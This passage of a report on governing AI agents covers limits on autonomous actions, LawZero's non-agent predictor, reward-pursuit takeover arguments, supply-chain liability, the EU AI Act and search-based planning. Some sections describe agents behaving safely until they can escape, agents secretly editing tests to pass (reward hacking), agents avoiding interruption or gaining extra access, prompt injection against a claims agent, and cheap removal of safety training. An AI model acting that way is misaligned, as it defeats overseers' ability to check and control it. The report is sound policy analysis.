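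Adding a limit on the computing an agent uses while it works would not solve this. Agents save results and reuse them, so it is unclear where one run ends. Several copies can search in parallel, possibly without their owners knowing of one another. An agent that keeps learning can also learn to reach the results of a long search without repeating it, and then plan just as well with far less computation.

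Osogami would instead limit how many actions an agent can take in a row without human involvement. If experience shows that all sequences of up to T − 1 actions carry very low risk, the regulator would allow T. Evidence from sequences of that length could later justify a longer limit. Developers or deployers would submit a list of the actions the agent may take, the proposed limit and the evidence for it. They could count only actions that affect the world, such as calling another company's software, and leave out those with negligible outside effects, such as generating a word. The agent would keep its own count and stop at the limit.

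This test has two advantages over one based on compute. It covers a small model that plans well, and a country can apply it to any agent operating there, including one built on downloaded weights. It would also make deployers answerable, whereas the ban proposed in *Science* falls almost entirely on those who build the agent.

Actions are hard to count because one command can start a program that runs for a week, while a thousand mouse clicks may only fill in a form. When agents work together, Osogami would count their actions jointly, so the 64 agents in the Bun port would share one limit. He has no solution for agents that cooperate by chance.

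The agent in the 300-day example poses a more serious problem. It would behave safely in every run shorter than the one it needed, so the regulator would keep raising the limit. Osogami knows that agents may behave well until a chosen date, and he offers the proposal as a baseline for further research. The limit gives real protection while it is shorter than the time any successful escape would take, provided the person who steps in does more than click "continue". A plan could also survive the interruption if the agent can leave notes for its next run.

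A regulator could use both tests, and Osogami himself wants to keep training compute as one part of a wider system. A compute test gives regulators a warning before a model exists, which a limit on actions can't do, but the limit still works when a model needs little compute or someone has already released its weights.

### Less autonomy, or no agent

Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, reach a similar conclusion without relying on reward. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), they argue that risks to people grow as people hand over more control. They rank systems from a model that has no influence on what a program does next to one that writes and runs its own code beyond limits set in advance, and they oppose building the latter.

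Their case rests on ordinary failures as well as extreme ones. An agent that makes mistakes does more harm if it can act on them, and one with access to private data can leak it. They recall a 1980 false alarm in which American warning systems reported incoming Soviet missiles and people discovered the error by checking other sources. A reader who doubts that an AI will ever pursue reward at humanity's expense can still accept all of this. The argument is less helpful for deciding how much autonomy to allow. Coding agents already write and run their own code, and limits in the harness, which a user can often loosen, keep them below Mitchell's top level.

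Bengio's answer is to build powerful AI that isn't an agent. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit, to develop what he calls Scientist AI, a system that estimates how likely statements are to be true and has no goals of its own. Michael Cohen is also listed on LawZero's team and, according to his page there, is looking for designs that violate the assumptions behind his own warning.

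LawZero's main result so far is a mathematical safety case, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026). LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) explains the two design choices behind it. Training teaches the predictor to separate "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that it can explain what people write without adopting their aims. Training also never rewards the predictor for what its answers cause in the world, a property LawZero calls consequence invariance. The predictor would score the same whether or not it influenced anyone, so escaping would not raise its score.

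The paper argues that, under stated conditions, training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To cause serious harm, the predictor would have to coordinate false answers across many separate questions. Training does not encourage this and penalises the inaccuracy. Under those conditions, a more accurate predictor is also safer.

The proof's assumptions may not hold in a real system, and LawZero proposes experiments to find out. The proof also doesn't cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or larger agents that contain the predictor. The last gap matters a lot because anyone could ask an honest predictor which action would best serve a goal, carry out the answer and ask again. The loop would act as an agent even if the model inside it had no goals. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a post on the LessWrong forum, makes a related complaint that the project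 would run into the same alignment failures as agents. LawZero says its current research is on extending the proof to the cases it doesn't cover.

LawZero also wants to use the predictor to check other companies' agents and block their harmful actions. Bengio says in TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* that the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. LawZero started with $30 million. Anthropic spends that much on compute and infrastructure in about seven hours at its third-quarter rate, so LawZero would need a government or a large AI company to pay for a frontier-scale version.

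In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. Bengio told CBS News that he had since moved up his estimate of when things could go wrong, and that LawZero had turned to shorter-term goals. LawZero now wants to show that a different way of training can avoid reward hacking. The safety case is a theoretical result, and it is not yet known whether it holds for a trained system.

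### Do today's agents fit the argument?

Unlike the agent in the proof, commercial agents are language models that learned first from human text and then from rewards on tasks that end. Cohen called such models an "unholy hybrid" on the Center for AI Policy Podcast and said that their strength came mainly from imitation. Training that adds up reward over a three-hour programming task gives the model no direct reason to secure its reward for the next thousand days.

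Some researchers go further and doubt that reinforcement learning makes a system pursue reward at all. Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward strengthens whatever habits preceded it. A model that earns reward by fixing bugs may form a habit of fixing bugs without coming to pursue reward. Humans are a partial example, since many would refuse to enter a machine that gave them pleasant experiences forever. Cohen accepts that people differ from his agent in this way, but says nobody understands the brain well enough to explain why.

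He replies that better learning algorithms will find more of the ways to earn reward, including unwelcome ones. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) makes a similar point about agents that alter the program calculating their reward. People can see how this would raise the score, so there is no reason in principle why an advanced system could not see it too.

Reward hacking in current models gives this reply some support. Suppose a model has a 0.5 chance of passing a three-hour task honestly, and a 0.8 chance if it spends a minute secretly editing the test. Its expected reward is higher if it cheats, even though the horizon is only three hours. But a model that edits a test may have learned a trick that worked in training, without any general drive for reward. This evidence makes small acts of tampering plausible, but a takeover remains much more speculative.

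Longer training tasks weaken the objection. An agent on a week-long task needs continued access to machines, files and perhaps other agents. If developers reward only the finished result, training may favour agents that acquire extra access or avoid interruption. Researchers now also train planning more directly. *Learning When to Plan* (2025) found that agents did worse on long tasks when they planned before every action, and that never planning also limited their performance. It used example data and then reinforcement learning to teach models when planning was worth the effort.

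But a week is still a bounded horizon, and it is unclear whether a model would carry any goal from one task to the next. Developers disclose little about the length of their training tasks. A regulator worried by Cohen's argument should ask them for it, since task length is more relevant to his premise than the total number of arithmetic operations.

### Where the ban would begin and end

The definition is a much better fit for a program that explicitly compares plans than for a language model that has learned to write them. A chess program clearly prefers one line of play to another, and only its narrow goal makes it harmless. Lawyers could dispute at length whether the companies behind Claude and GPT-6.2 Astra "designed" those models to prefer plans that serve a long-term goal. OpenAI's planned automated researcher would fit the definition better than either, because much of a researcher's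 job is choosing among long courses of action.

The exemption for imitators has a similar problem. Cohen concedes that someone might retrain an imitator towards another objective and bring out abilities well beyond those of the people it copied. Cursor has already done this kind of retraining on a modest scale with Moonshot's Kimi. A compute limit that counted only Cursor's own training would miss the compute Moonshot had already used on the model.

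Cohen expects the rule to catch some safe systems, but argues that society can't wait for a perfect definition if the first serious failure could be irreversible. This argument is reasonable if the danger is close and the ban starts well above today's capabilities. It is much less persuasive as a reason to withdraw agents already in use, because there is little evidence that those agents meet its premises.

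A ban in one country might also just move the work to another. Cohen proposes that governments sign treaties with ways of verifying compliance, and restrict the hardware available to countries that won't sign. Chip ownership makes this more plausible, since American companies own most of the world's AI compute and Chinese companies own very little. A few governments could probably enforce a ban on the very largest training runs.

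But Chinese developers have kept fairly close to the frontier despite hardware controls, which suggests that such controls might delay development by months rather than decades. A country that stopped alone would also lose its lead to those that continued. CBS News quotes Bengio calling for a stop to the race and, most urgently, for action on the computing power used to train the next generation. He does not specify how to slow down or what oversight that would need. Limits on how agents operate would be easier for one country to adopt alone, because it could enforce them against anyone doing business there, but they would not protect it from an agent that escaped control elsewhere.

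## The case for sharing responsibility along the supply chain

Osogami's limit on how many actions an agent may take in a row would bind the insurer that uses a claims agent as well as the company that built it. Some researchers and lawyers would extend that idea to everything that makes an agent safe or dangerous, with each party answering for the part it controls. The same model can do much more harm if it can pay insurance claims than if it can only read them. The builder, not the model's developer, chooses the agent's tools, the insurer decides which accounts and records those tools can reach, and the clerk decides what to ask for.

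### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

The economic argument for sharing responsibility comes from accident law. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way is to make the "cheapest cost avoider" pay for the accident, since that party then has a reason to prevent it whenever prevention costs less. In a 1972 article, he and Jon Hirschoff proposed placing liability on the party best placed to compare the costs of accidents and prevention and act on the comparison. This test suits AI agents better, because a company may be able to prevent a harm cheaply without knowing that it needs to.

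Suppose some claimants send the insurer documents with hidden instructions for its agent to approve their claims, which security researchers call prompt injection. In this invented example, the attacks would cost an expected $1 million a year if nobody acted, and three parties could each reduce that loss.

| Party | Precaution | Yearly cost | Loss averted if only this party acts | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
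| Model developer | Train the model to ignore instructions in documents | $600,000 | $500,000 | −$100,000 |
| Agent builder | Scan documents before the model reads them | $200,000 | $600,000 | $400,000 |
| Insurer | Have a clerk approve large payments | $50,000 | $700,000 | $650,000 |

The insurer can prevent the loss most cheaply. Once its clerks approve large payments, the expected loss falls to $300,000. The builder's scan would prevent 60% of that, or $180,000, which is less than the scan costs. If this insurer were the only customer, the other two parties should do nothing.

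But builders usually have many customers. If 50 insurers with the same problem buy the agent and the scan's total cost stays the same, the cost per insurer falls to $4,000, and the scan still averts $180,000 for each. The developer's training then costs $12,000 per insurer and averts half of the remaining $120,000. All three precautions are now worthwhile. This assumes that each one catches the same share of whatever the others miss, which is optimistic, because text that the scan misses may well mislead the model too.

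The more customers share a model, the stronger the case for having its developer fix faults at the source. But the developer can't know how much a particular insurer lets its agent pay out without human approval.

Preventing some harms takes two precautions together. Suppose the agent can open every customer's medical records, and leaks cost policyholders an expected $400,000 a year. For $80,000, the builder could add a setting that restricts the agent to the claim it is working on. The insurer would have to spend $40,000 fitting that setting to its records. Neither measure works alone, but together they prevent the whole loss for $120,000.

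Making each company pay half of the loss might not be enough. Each would owe $200,000, but the builder would gain from spending $80,000 only if it expected the insurer to act too. The insurer would be in the same position, so they might both act or both wait.

Giving each company a separate duty solves this. Suppose a company pays for the whole loss if it alone skips its precaution, and the two split the loss equally if both skip theirs. The builder then pays $80,000 if it takes its precaution. If it doesn't, it pays $400,000 when the insurer has taken its own precaution and $200,000 when the insurer hasn't. Taking the precaution is cheaper for the builder in both cases, and the same is true for the insurer.

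The law could instead put the whole loss on the insurer and leave it to pay the builder for the setting. That can work for a large insurer, but a small one buying a standard product has little power to negotiate. Separate duties are also hard to apply in practice, because a court has to establish who skipped which precaution, and often only the companies have the records.

### What agent builders disclose

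*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the main evidence on how well companies document their part of the chain. It covers 30 products, chosen from 95 candidates found through AI-assisted searches. Each product had to meet four criteria for an agent, be prominent (for example, by having a developer worth at least $1 billion), and be a general-purpose product that non-programmers could use. Seven of the researchers recorded 45 pieces of information about each product, using public documents and some correspondence with the companies, and a second person checked every entry.

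Most of these products use a model from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. Staufer and colleagues describe the share as "nearly all" in one place and a majority in another, without giving an exact count. Of the 30 products in the AI Agent Index, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make ten, and Chinese developers with their own models make five. The other 15 come from companies such as Salesforce, SAP and Perplexity, most of which rely on other companies' models. A fault in one model family could therefore appear in many companies' products at once, and fixing it in the model would take less work than fixing it in each product.

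Testing the model isn't enough, because developers add an agent's tools and permissions afterward. The AI Agent Index lists published safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of the 13 most autonomous agents: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. All four come from companies that also train the underlying model. Public evidence is therefore scarcest for independent builders, who most need to show how someone else's model behaves inside their products.

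A search for eight kinds of safety information on each of the 30 agents found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries. Business agents had the largest share of empty entries, at 66%, compared with 44% for chat products. Four agents, including HubSpot's Breeze and IBM's watsonx, could act on their own but had no documented way for a user to stop them.

Breeze, from the marketing and customer-service software company HubSpot, is a good example of divided control. Businesses make their own agents by filling in templates, and the agents run on OpenAI's models. By default, a person has to approve the agents' actions, but the customer can set up agents that start automatically and work in the background without approval. Staufer and colleagues point out that HubSpot can't foresee every use and that the customer can't inspect the model. They conclude that in chains like this "no single entity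 bears clear responsibility".

The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries. About a quarter replied, but they gave substantive comments on only four of the 30 products.

A study of public documents can't show that a company failed to test its agent, because the company may have kept the results private. The Index didn't test the agents either, so a well-documented product could be less safe than a poorly documented one. It also leaves out specialised products and systems that companies use only internally. Cursor, Devin and Harvey were among the 95 candidates but not the final 30. The data is almost a year old. The Index is good evidence that outsiders can't check most builders' work, but it doesn't measure how often divided responsibility leads to harm.

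### How the EU divides the duties

The EU's 2024 AI Act, which contains the rules for general-purpose models, also sets duties for companies further down the supply chain. A "provider" develops a model or system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. A "deployer" uses a system in its professional work, and one company can be both a provider and a deployer.

| Party | When the duties apply | Main duties |
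|---|---|---|
| Model provider | It puts a general-purpose model on the EU market | Besides its wider duties, tell companies building on the model what it can and can't do |
| Company that modifies a model | Its change is large enough to make it a model provider too | The same kinds of duties, but only for the change |
| System provider | It sells a high-risk system, or puts one into service for its own use | Manage risks, make human oversight possible, build in record-keeping and check that the system meets the rules before release |
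| Deployer | It uses a high-risk system at work | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, keep logs for at least six months, and stop and report if it appears dangerous |

Most of the duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. When they do, this scheme will resemble the separate duties in the medical-records example, since the provider will have to make oversight possible and the deployer will have to supply the people who do it.

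Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model normally becomes a model provider if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 10^25 operations, which would cost about $14 million at $2 per chip-hour. The rule is meant for work like Cursor's retraining of Kimi. But a company can remove a model's safeguards with far less compute. In *BadLlama* (2023), Pranav Gade and colleagues undid the safety training of one of Meta's Llama 2 chat models for less than $200.

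Agents fit this scheme badly. Most of the Act's high-risk categories depend on a system's intended use, and a general-purpose agent can do almost anything. An employer that uses one to rank job applicants may turn it into a high-risk system. The Act then treats the employer as the system's provider, with all of a provider's duties. The original builder normally has to give the employer information and technical access, unless it clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

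The list of categories also produces odd results. It covers pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance, but not claims handling by a private insurer. An agent that recommends refusing to pay for an operation could therefore fall outside most of these duties, while one that decides eligibility for public healthcare would fall within them.

Another difficulty is that agents choose some of their suppliers while they work. The Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have written agreements with the companies that supply its tools and components. That makes sense when engineers choose the parts in advance, but an agent browsing the web might use a service whose owner has no contract with anyone in the chain and doesn't know that the customer is an agent.

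### Lessons from agency law

People have long had to decide who is responsible when one person acts for another. Noam Kolt, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and a senior co-author of the Index, applies that experience to AI in *Governing AI Agents* (2025). He draws on the common law of agency, which covers relationships such as that between a client and a broker, and on the economics of delegation. In both, a "principal" authorizes someone else to act.

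Kolt uses agency law to identify problems with AI agents, and his argument doesn't depend on software having the legal status of a human agent. One problem is unequal information, since the principal often can't tell how well the work is going. Another is discretion. If a clerk tells an agent to "clear the backlog" and it approves every claim, the instruction literally allowed this, but the clerk obviously didn't intend it. A third is loyalty. A customer may think a shopping agent is working for them, but it might favour stores that pay its builder.

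Principals use incentives, monitoring and penalties to deal with these problems in human agents. Kolt argues that each may work poorly for AI. A bonus or the threat of dismissal has no obvious equivalent for software, and people can't easily follow thousands of fast decisions made for reasons they can't interpret. He therefore wants new technical and legal mechanisms based on three principles: inclusivity, visibility and liability. Inclusivity means agents should take account of people other than their users, and visibility means others can find out which agents are operating and what they are doing.

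If the law treated AI systems like human agents, an outsider harmed by one would have someone to sue. An employer normally answers for harm its employees cause in the course of their work, even if it did nothing wrong itself. A similar rule for AI would make the deployer answerable first, and the deployer could then try to recover what it paid from the builder or developer. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia reached a comparable result on different legal grounds. Air Canada's chatbot had given a customer wrong information about bereavement fares, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to compensate the customer.

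That rule is simple for the injured person. It does less to reduce accidents when the deployer could have done little to prevent them, unless the deployer can recover the cost from the company that could have prevented them.

### A supplier's power over an agent builder

Model suppliers can influence builders without any new law by threatening to cut them off. OpenAI made this threat to Cursor two weeks after SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of the company on 14 August 2026.

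OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* proposed 12 November as the date to end Cursor's access to its models. OpenAI's contract with Cursor allowed it to cancel within a limited period after a change of owner, and that date gave Cursor the longest notice the contract provided for. Until then, Cursor would keep the models it had but get no new ones. OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms, and pointed out that Elon Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had broken them. According to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*, xAI had used the output of OpenAI's models to train its own.

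The threat was less serious for Cursor than it sounds. International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* quotes Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, who put OpenAI's share of user traffic at about 5%. Programmers could also have kept using the models in Cursor by paying OpenAI directly or going through a cloud company. Anthropic also promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor.

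OpenAI extended Cursor's access past the planned 12 November cutoff without setting a new date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. SpaceX renamed the product Grok Build on 30 November, and two days later the companies announced a new agreement. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the product now offers all the GPT-6 models, including Astra. OpenAI says the agreement includes stronger protections on how SpaceX can use the models and their outputs, but neither company has described those protections in detail. They also did not publish the financial terms, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*.

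The case supports the supply-chain view in one respect, which is that a supplier can make access depend on how a builder behaves. OpenAI said it normally does this through custom contracts with large partners, partly for safety. It also said it made the decision partly because it was responsible for how people would use Astra. The threat may have helped OpenAI get better terms, though outsiders can't tell whether those terms make anyone safer.

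The dispute also shows the risk of relying on suppliers to police builders. OpenAI complained mainly about broken contracts and copied outputs, and had not accused anyone of running a dangerous agent. It also sells Codex to the same programmers. In an earlier dispute, in June 2025, Anthropic restricted the coding tool Windsurf's access to Claude amid reports that OpenAI might buy Windsurf, according to AI Central's *Access Revoked*. A supplier that competes with its customers has reasons unrelated to safety for cutting them off, and for keeping a careless customer that is profitable.

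### Can anyone still be held to account?

Dividing the duties may leave an injured person with nobody who will accept the blame, since each company might be partly right to fault another. The developer can say that the builder gave the model too much access, the builder can blame the insurer's settings, and the insurer can say that it received no warning about what the model did.

One reply is joint and several liability, which lets an injured person recover full compensation from any company that shares the blame and leaves the companies to divide the cost afterwards. The EU's new Product Liability Directive takes this approach for defective products, including software, put on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers makers of both finished products and defective components, and the injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness. But it compensates only individuals, for harms such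 as injury and damage to private property. A business that loses money because an agent paid false claims would have to rely on its contracts or ordinary national law.

Even full liability has little effect on a company that can't pay. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986. Suppose a small builder has $2 million in assets, and its agent has a 1% chance each year of causing a $50 million loss. A precaution that removes the risk for $300,000 is worth buying, because the expected loss is $500,000. But the builder can lose only its $2 million, so its own expected loss is $20,000 and it has little financial reason to buy the precaution. The law could require insurance, or make a richer company further up the chain, such as a frontier developer, pay what the builder can't.

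Small builders also have trouble finding faults in models they can't inspect. That is a good reason to make developers share test results and known weaknesses, as the EU does in part. But a builder can test its own agent, with the tools and permissions the agent will use, without seeing the model's weights. HubSpot, for example, could check whether a document with hidden instructions makes a Breeze agent change a customer's records. A builder can't reliably test for a model that behaves well until it detects a real opportunity to misbehave, so responsibility for that risk has to stay with the developer.

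Internal use is simpler because one company is the developer, the builder and the deployer. Dividing responsibility by control therefore assigns it to that company, as does the case for regulating frontier companies.

### Models that nobody can withdraw

OpenAI threatened to cut off Cursor, but Moonshot can't cut off a company that has downloaded Kimi. It could sue over a breach of the licence, but it can't make anyone install a safer version.

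One option is to ask more of open-source developers before release, since they can't correct their mistakes afterwards. They would have to test what a model can do after others have retrained it, as well as how it behaves with its safeguards in place. The EU partly does this. It excuses many open-source developers from supplying technical documents to regulators and to those who build on their models, but not if the models pose systemic risk.

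After release, responsibility would pass to the people who deploy the model. A company that assembles an agent from downloaded weights for its own use can be both provider and deployer under the AI Act. If a ministry runs Z.ai's model on its own servers, it may be the only party with the logs, so it is the obvious one to answer for the agent's permissions. Similarly, the EU's product liability directive doesn't cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a manufacturer that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for that product.

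Cloud companies that run open models for customers also have some control over how those models are used. The largest models need expensive hardware, so many customers will presumably rent it. The host can then suspend an account or refuse to offer a version with its safeguards removed. This doesn't help with smaller models, or with organisations that own enough hardware to run the large ones.

These replies work reasonably well for DoorDash or a ministry, which a court can find and which have something to lose, but badly for a criminal who downloads a capable model and removes its safeguards. Liability won't deter someone who expects not to be caught, and the developer may be in a country whose courts won't help. Sharing responsibility is therefore much better suited to accidents in ordinary commercial use than to deliberate misuse. The most important decision for preventing misuse is whether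 to publish the weights, and only the developer can make it.

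## Whether product development and research on planning can be separated

Several well-funded AI laboratories have few or no customers. They study how machines could learn and plan, and may not sell anything for years. If this research is a different kind of work from building commercial agents, a government could restrict advanced planning agents, as Cohen and colleagues propose, and leave coding assistants alone. If the two are the same work, limiting planning research would also hold back products, and a law that applies only when a product is sold would miss much of the research. Regulating whole companies avoids the question at OpenAI or Google, which do both, but not at a small laboratory that only does research.

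### Planning by search

The best-known research on machine planning comes from games. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. David Silver and colleagues published the full method in *Science* in 2018. AlphaZero's neural network takes a position and produces a policy, which gives each legal move a probability, and a value, which estimates the final result on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Before each move, the program uses both in a search:

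1. It starts from the current position and follows moves through the positions it has already examined, picking the move with the highest score each time.
2. When it reaches a new position, it runs the network there to get a policy and a value.
3. It carries that value back along the path and updates the running average for every move on it, switching the sign for the opponent's moves.
4. It repeats this 800 times during training, then plays a move, favouring those it visited most.

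The score in step 1 is the estimated value of a move plus a bonus for exploring it:

score(a) = Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + n(a))

Q(a) is the average value the search has found after move a, and P(a) is the policy's probability for that move. N is the number of visits to the position, and n(a) is how many of them continued with move a. A larger c gives exploration more weight. The table shows an invented position after 100 visits, with c = 1.25.

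| Move | Policy P | Visits n | Average value Q | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 70 | 0.10 | 0.088 | 0.188 |
| B | 0.4 | 25 | 0.05 | 0.192 | 0.242 |
| C | 0.1 | 5 | −0.10 | 0.208 | 0.108 |

The program tries B next. A looks better so far, but the policy rates B almost as highly and the search has visited it much less. If B's average stayed at 0.05, the search would return to A after 11 more visits.

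After each game, training moves the network's policy towards the proportion of search visits each move received, and its value estimate towards the game's result, which improves the next search. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs of the time, AlphaZero won 155 games, lost six and drew the rest. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million, because the network directed its search towards promising ones.

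AlphaZero needs the exact rules of the game to know where each move leads. Its successor MuZero, which Julian Schrittwieser and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2020, learns a model to use instead. One part of the network turns the board or screen into an internal state. Another predicts the reward and the next internal state for any action, and a third produces the policy and value. The search works much as it does in AlphaZero but runs entirely on predictions. Training only requires the internal state to yield accurate rewards, values and policies, not to resemble the real board, so the model can ignore details that don't affect decisions.

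MuZero matched AlphaZero at board games and set a new record across 57 Atari video games, whose rules it was never given. In principle the same approach could work in an office, where nobody can write down the rules. But prediction errors accumulate over long sequences of steps. A model that predicts each step correctly 99% of the time gets 50 steps in a row right about 60% of the time and 500 in a row less than 1% of the time.

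### How commercial agents learn long tasks

A commercial agent starts from a model trained on human text, so it can write a passable plan before anyone rewards it for one. Reinforcement learning then makes it better at finishing tasks. DeepSeek has published one widely used method, group relative policy optimisation. The model attempts the same task several times, and a program scores each attempt. Attempt i gets the weight

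A(i) = (r(i) − mean of r) / standard deviation of r

where r is the score. Training makes the actions in attempts with positive weights more likely and the others less likely. Suppose two of eight attempts to fix a bug pass the tests and earn 1, while the other six earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each success gets a weight of +1.73 and each failure −0.58.

Long tasks are hard to train on because every step in an attempt gets the same weight. If a successful attempt has 5,000 steps and the agent spent 1,000 of them on a wrong theory, training reinforces those 1,000 along with the rest. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. The mistakes average out over many attempts, but a longer task needs more attempts, and each attempt takes more computation. Rare success is also a problem. If the agent succeeds 1% of the time, about 92% of groups of eight attempts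 contain no success. Every attempt in such a group gets the same score, so the group contributes nothing to training.

Developers can reward partial progress, such as each test that passes, or train a second model to judge individual steps. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected about 800,000 human judgements of steps in mathematical solutions. A model trained on these judgements chose among many candidate solutions and got 78% of the problems right, compared with 72% for a model trained only on final answers. Steps are harder to judge in most other work, and an agent can learn to fool the model that judges them.

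AlphaZero's method has been difficult to transfer to language models. In its 2025 paper on the reasoning model R1, DeepSeek says it tried tree search on text and gave up. A chess position usually has a few dozen legal moves, whereas a language model chooses each token (a word or part of one) from tens of thousands. DeepSeek also struggled to train a value model good enough to guide the search. Other developers may have got further since then without publishing their results.

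Some of an agent's ability to do long tasks comes from the harness. Suppose a prompt can hold 200,000 tokens and each step adds 2,000. The prompt fills up after 100 steps, so a job of 5,000 steps needs about 50 summaries. If each summary has a 1% chance of dropping something the agent will need, the agent will lose something on about 40% of such jobs. Stored notes reduce the loss because the agent can look up a fact again. Subagents also help, because each can read a lot in its own prompt and return only a short result. Anthropic reported in 2025 that a team of Claude agents did 90% better than a single agent on an internal research test. The team also used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat.

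These methods let an agent work for a week even if none of its training attempts lasted a week.

### What each method optimises, and for how long

| System | What it optimises | Period that counts |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | The expected result of the game | Until the game ends |
| MuZero on Atari | Points, with later ones counting for less | Mostly the next 20 seconds or so |
| Commercial agent | The score on a practice task, during training | One attempt, of a length developers rarely disclose |

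MuZero's horizon comes from its discount, which multiplies a reward by 0.997 for each decision before it arrives. A point scored 333 decisions from now therefore counts for about 37% of its value. At 15 decisions a second, 333 decisions take about 22 seconds of play. Even a famous planning system can therefore have a very short horizon in the sense that worries Cohen.

AlphaZero and MuZero compare possible futures every time they act, which a commercial agent doesn't have to do. A user can also change a commercial agent's goal by typing a sentence, whereas AlphaZero would need retraining to pursue any goal other than winning. These technical differences are the best reason to treat search-based planning as a separate subject.

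Researchers can combine the two methods, though. Google DeepMind, which also sells Gemini, built AlphaProof by joining a language model to AlphaZero-style search and using a proof-checking program to supply the reward. Together with a second system for geometry, AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Proofs suit this approach because software can check every step, as it can in chess, so the result doesn't show that search will work for office tasks. But because AlphaProof uses both methods, it would be hard to write a law that separates language models from planning.

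### Laboratories that keep research apart

Silver and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in their 2025 paper on the "Era of Experience" that human data can improve AI only up to a point. They want agents to learn mainly from the results of their own actions. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round*, the agents would use world models, internal simulations like MuZero's, to predict those results. The agents would keep adapting for months or years. Silver and Sutton also want rewards to come from measurable effects, such as a user's exam results, instead of people's opinions of an answer. They acknowledge that people would have fewer chances to intervene when agents pursue long-term goals on their own.

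Silver left Google DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence in London to pursue this idea. Kahn's *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (2026) reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of about $5 billion, and calls this Europe's largest seed round (a start-up's first big investment). Exame's *Quem é David Silver* (2026) describes the goal as a "superlearner" that discovers general knowledge without large collections of human data, and notes that the company had no established commercial product. Ineffable doesn't seem to have published results yet. Four of its six new "cofounders" are former DeepMind colleagues of Silver's, so it has people who have made this approach work in games.

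The rules of a game provide a perfect simulator in which a program can play millions of games cheaply, and the winner is always clear. Ineffable will have neither advantage, and a general learner needs some substitute for both. If people supply the simulator and the reward, they also reintroduce much human knowledge.

Oak Lab, which Sutton founded with his former student Khurram Javed, rejects the idea that a simulator could be good enough. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* explains their "big world hypothesis" that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's approximations need constant updating. The two founders call synthetic data "a big mistake".

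The main published evidence for Oak Lab's approach predates the company. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained ordinary neural networks on a long series of image-recognition tasks and found that the networks gradually became worse at learning new ones. The team preserved the ability to learn with continual backpropagation, which keeps resetting a small number of the least useful units. Sutton now says the ideas behind this method can also cure catastrophic forgetting, a different problem in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones. The 2024 experiments are weaker evidence for that claim.

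Core Automation is the project of Jerry Tworek, who worked on OpenAI's reasoning models and left in January 2026. The company is looking for learning algorithms beyond today's pre-training and reinforcement learning, and for a replacement for the transformer, the design behind current language models. Rzeczpospolita's *Polski naukowiec z OpenAI chce zbudować własne imperium* (2026) reported in January that the company was in talks to raise between $500 million and $1 billion. The article also mentions claims on social media that the company's systems might need a hundredth as much data as large language models. No published result appears to support those claims so far.

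Tworek makes the most direct argument for separation. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*, he said that fundamental research of this kind was no longer possible at a company as commercial as OpenAI. But Rzeczpospolita, citing *Wired*, reports that he also had trouble getting resources for his next projects and disagreed with OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, about technical direction. In his farewell letter, which was milder, he wrote of research that was hard to do at OpenAI. His claim is believable as an account of how a company with products divides its resources, but it is weak evidence that OpenAI has stopped doing basic research.

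Tworek's company is also a poor example of separation, because it may end up using today's agents to study alternatives to them. The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation* reports that the company wants to become the most automated AI laboratory in the world, starting with its own research.

Safe Superintelligence has made the most deliberate attempt to avoid products. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded it in 2024 with a plan to build a safe superintelligence before selling anything. It had raised about $3 billion by April 2025. Sutskever has said little about his methods except that AI systems need to generalise as reliably as people do, and the company has published no notable technical results. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said the company might release something before it builds superintelligence, partly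 because people need to see powerful AI to prepare for it.

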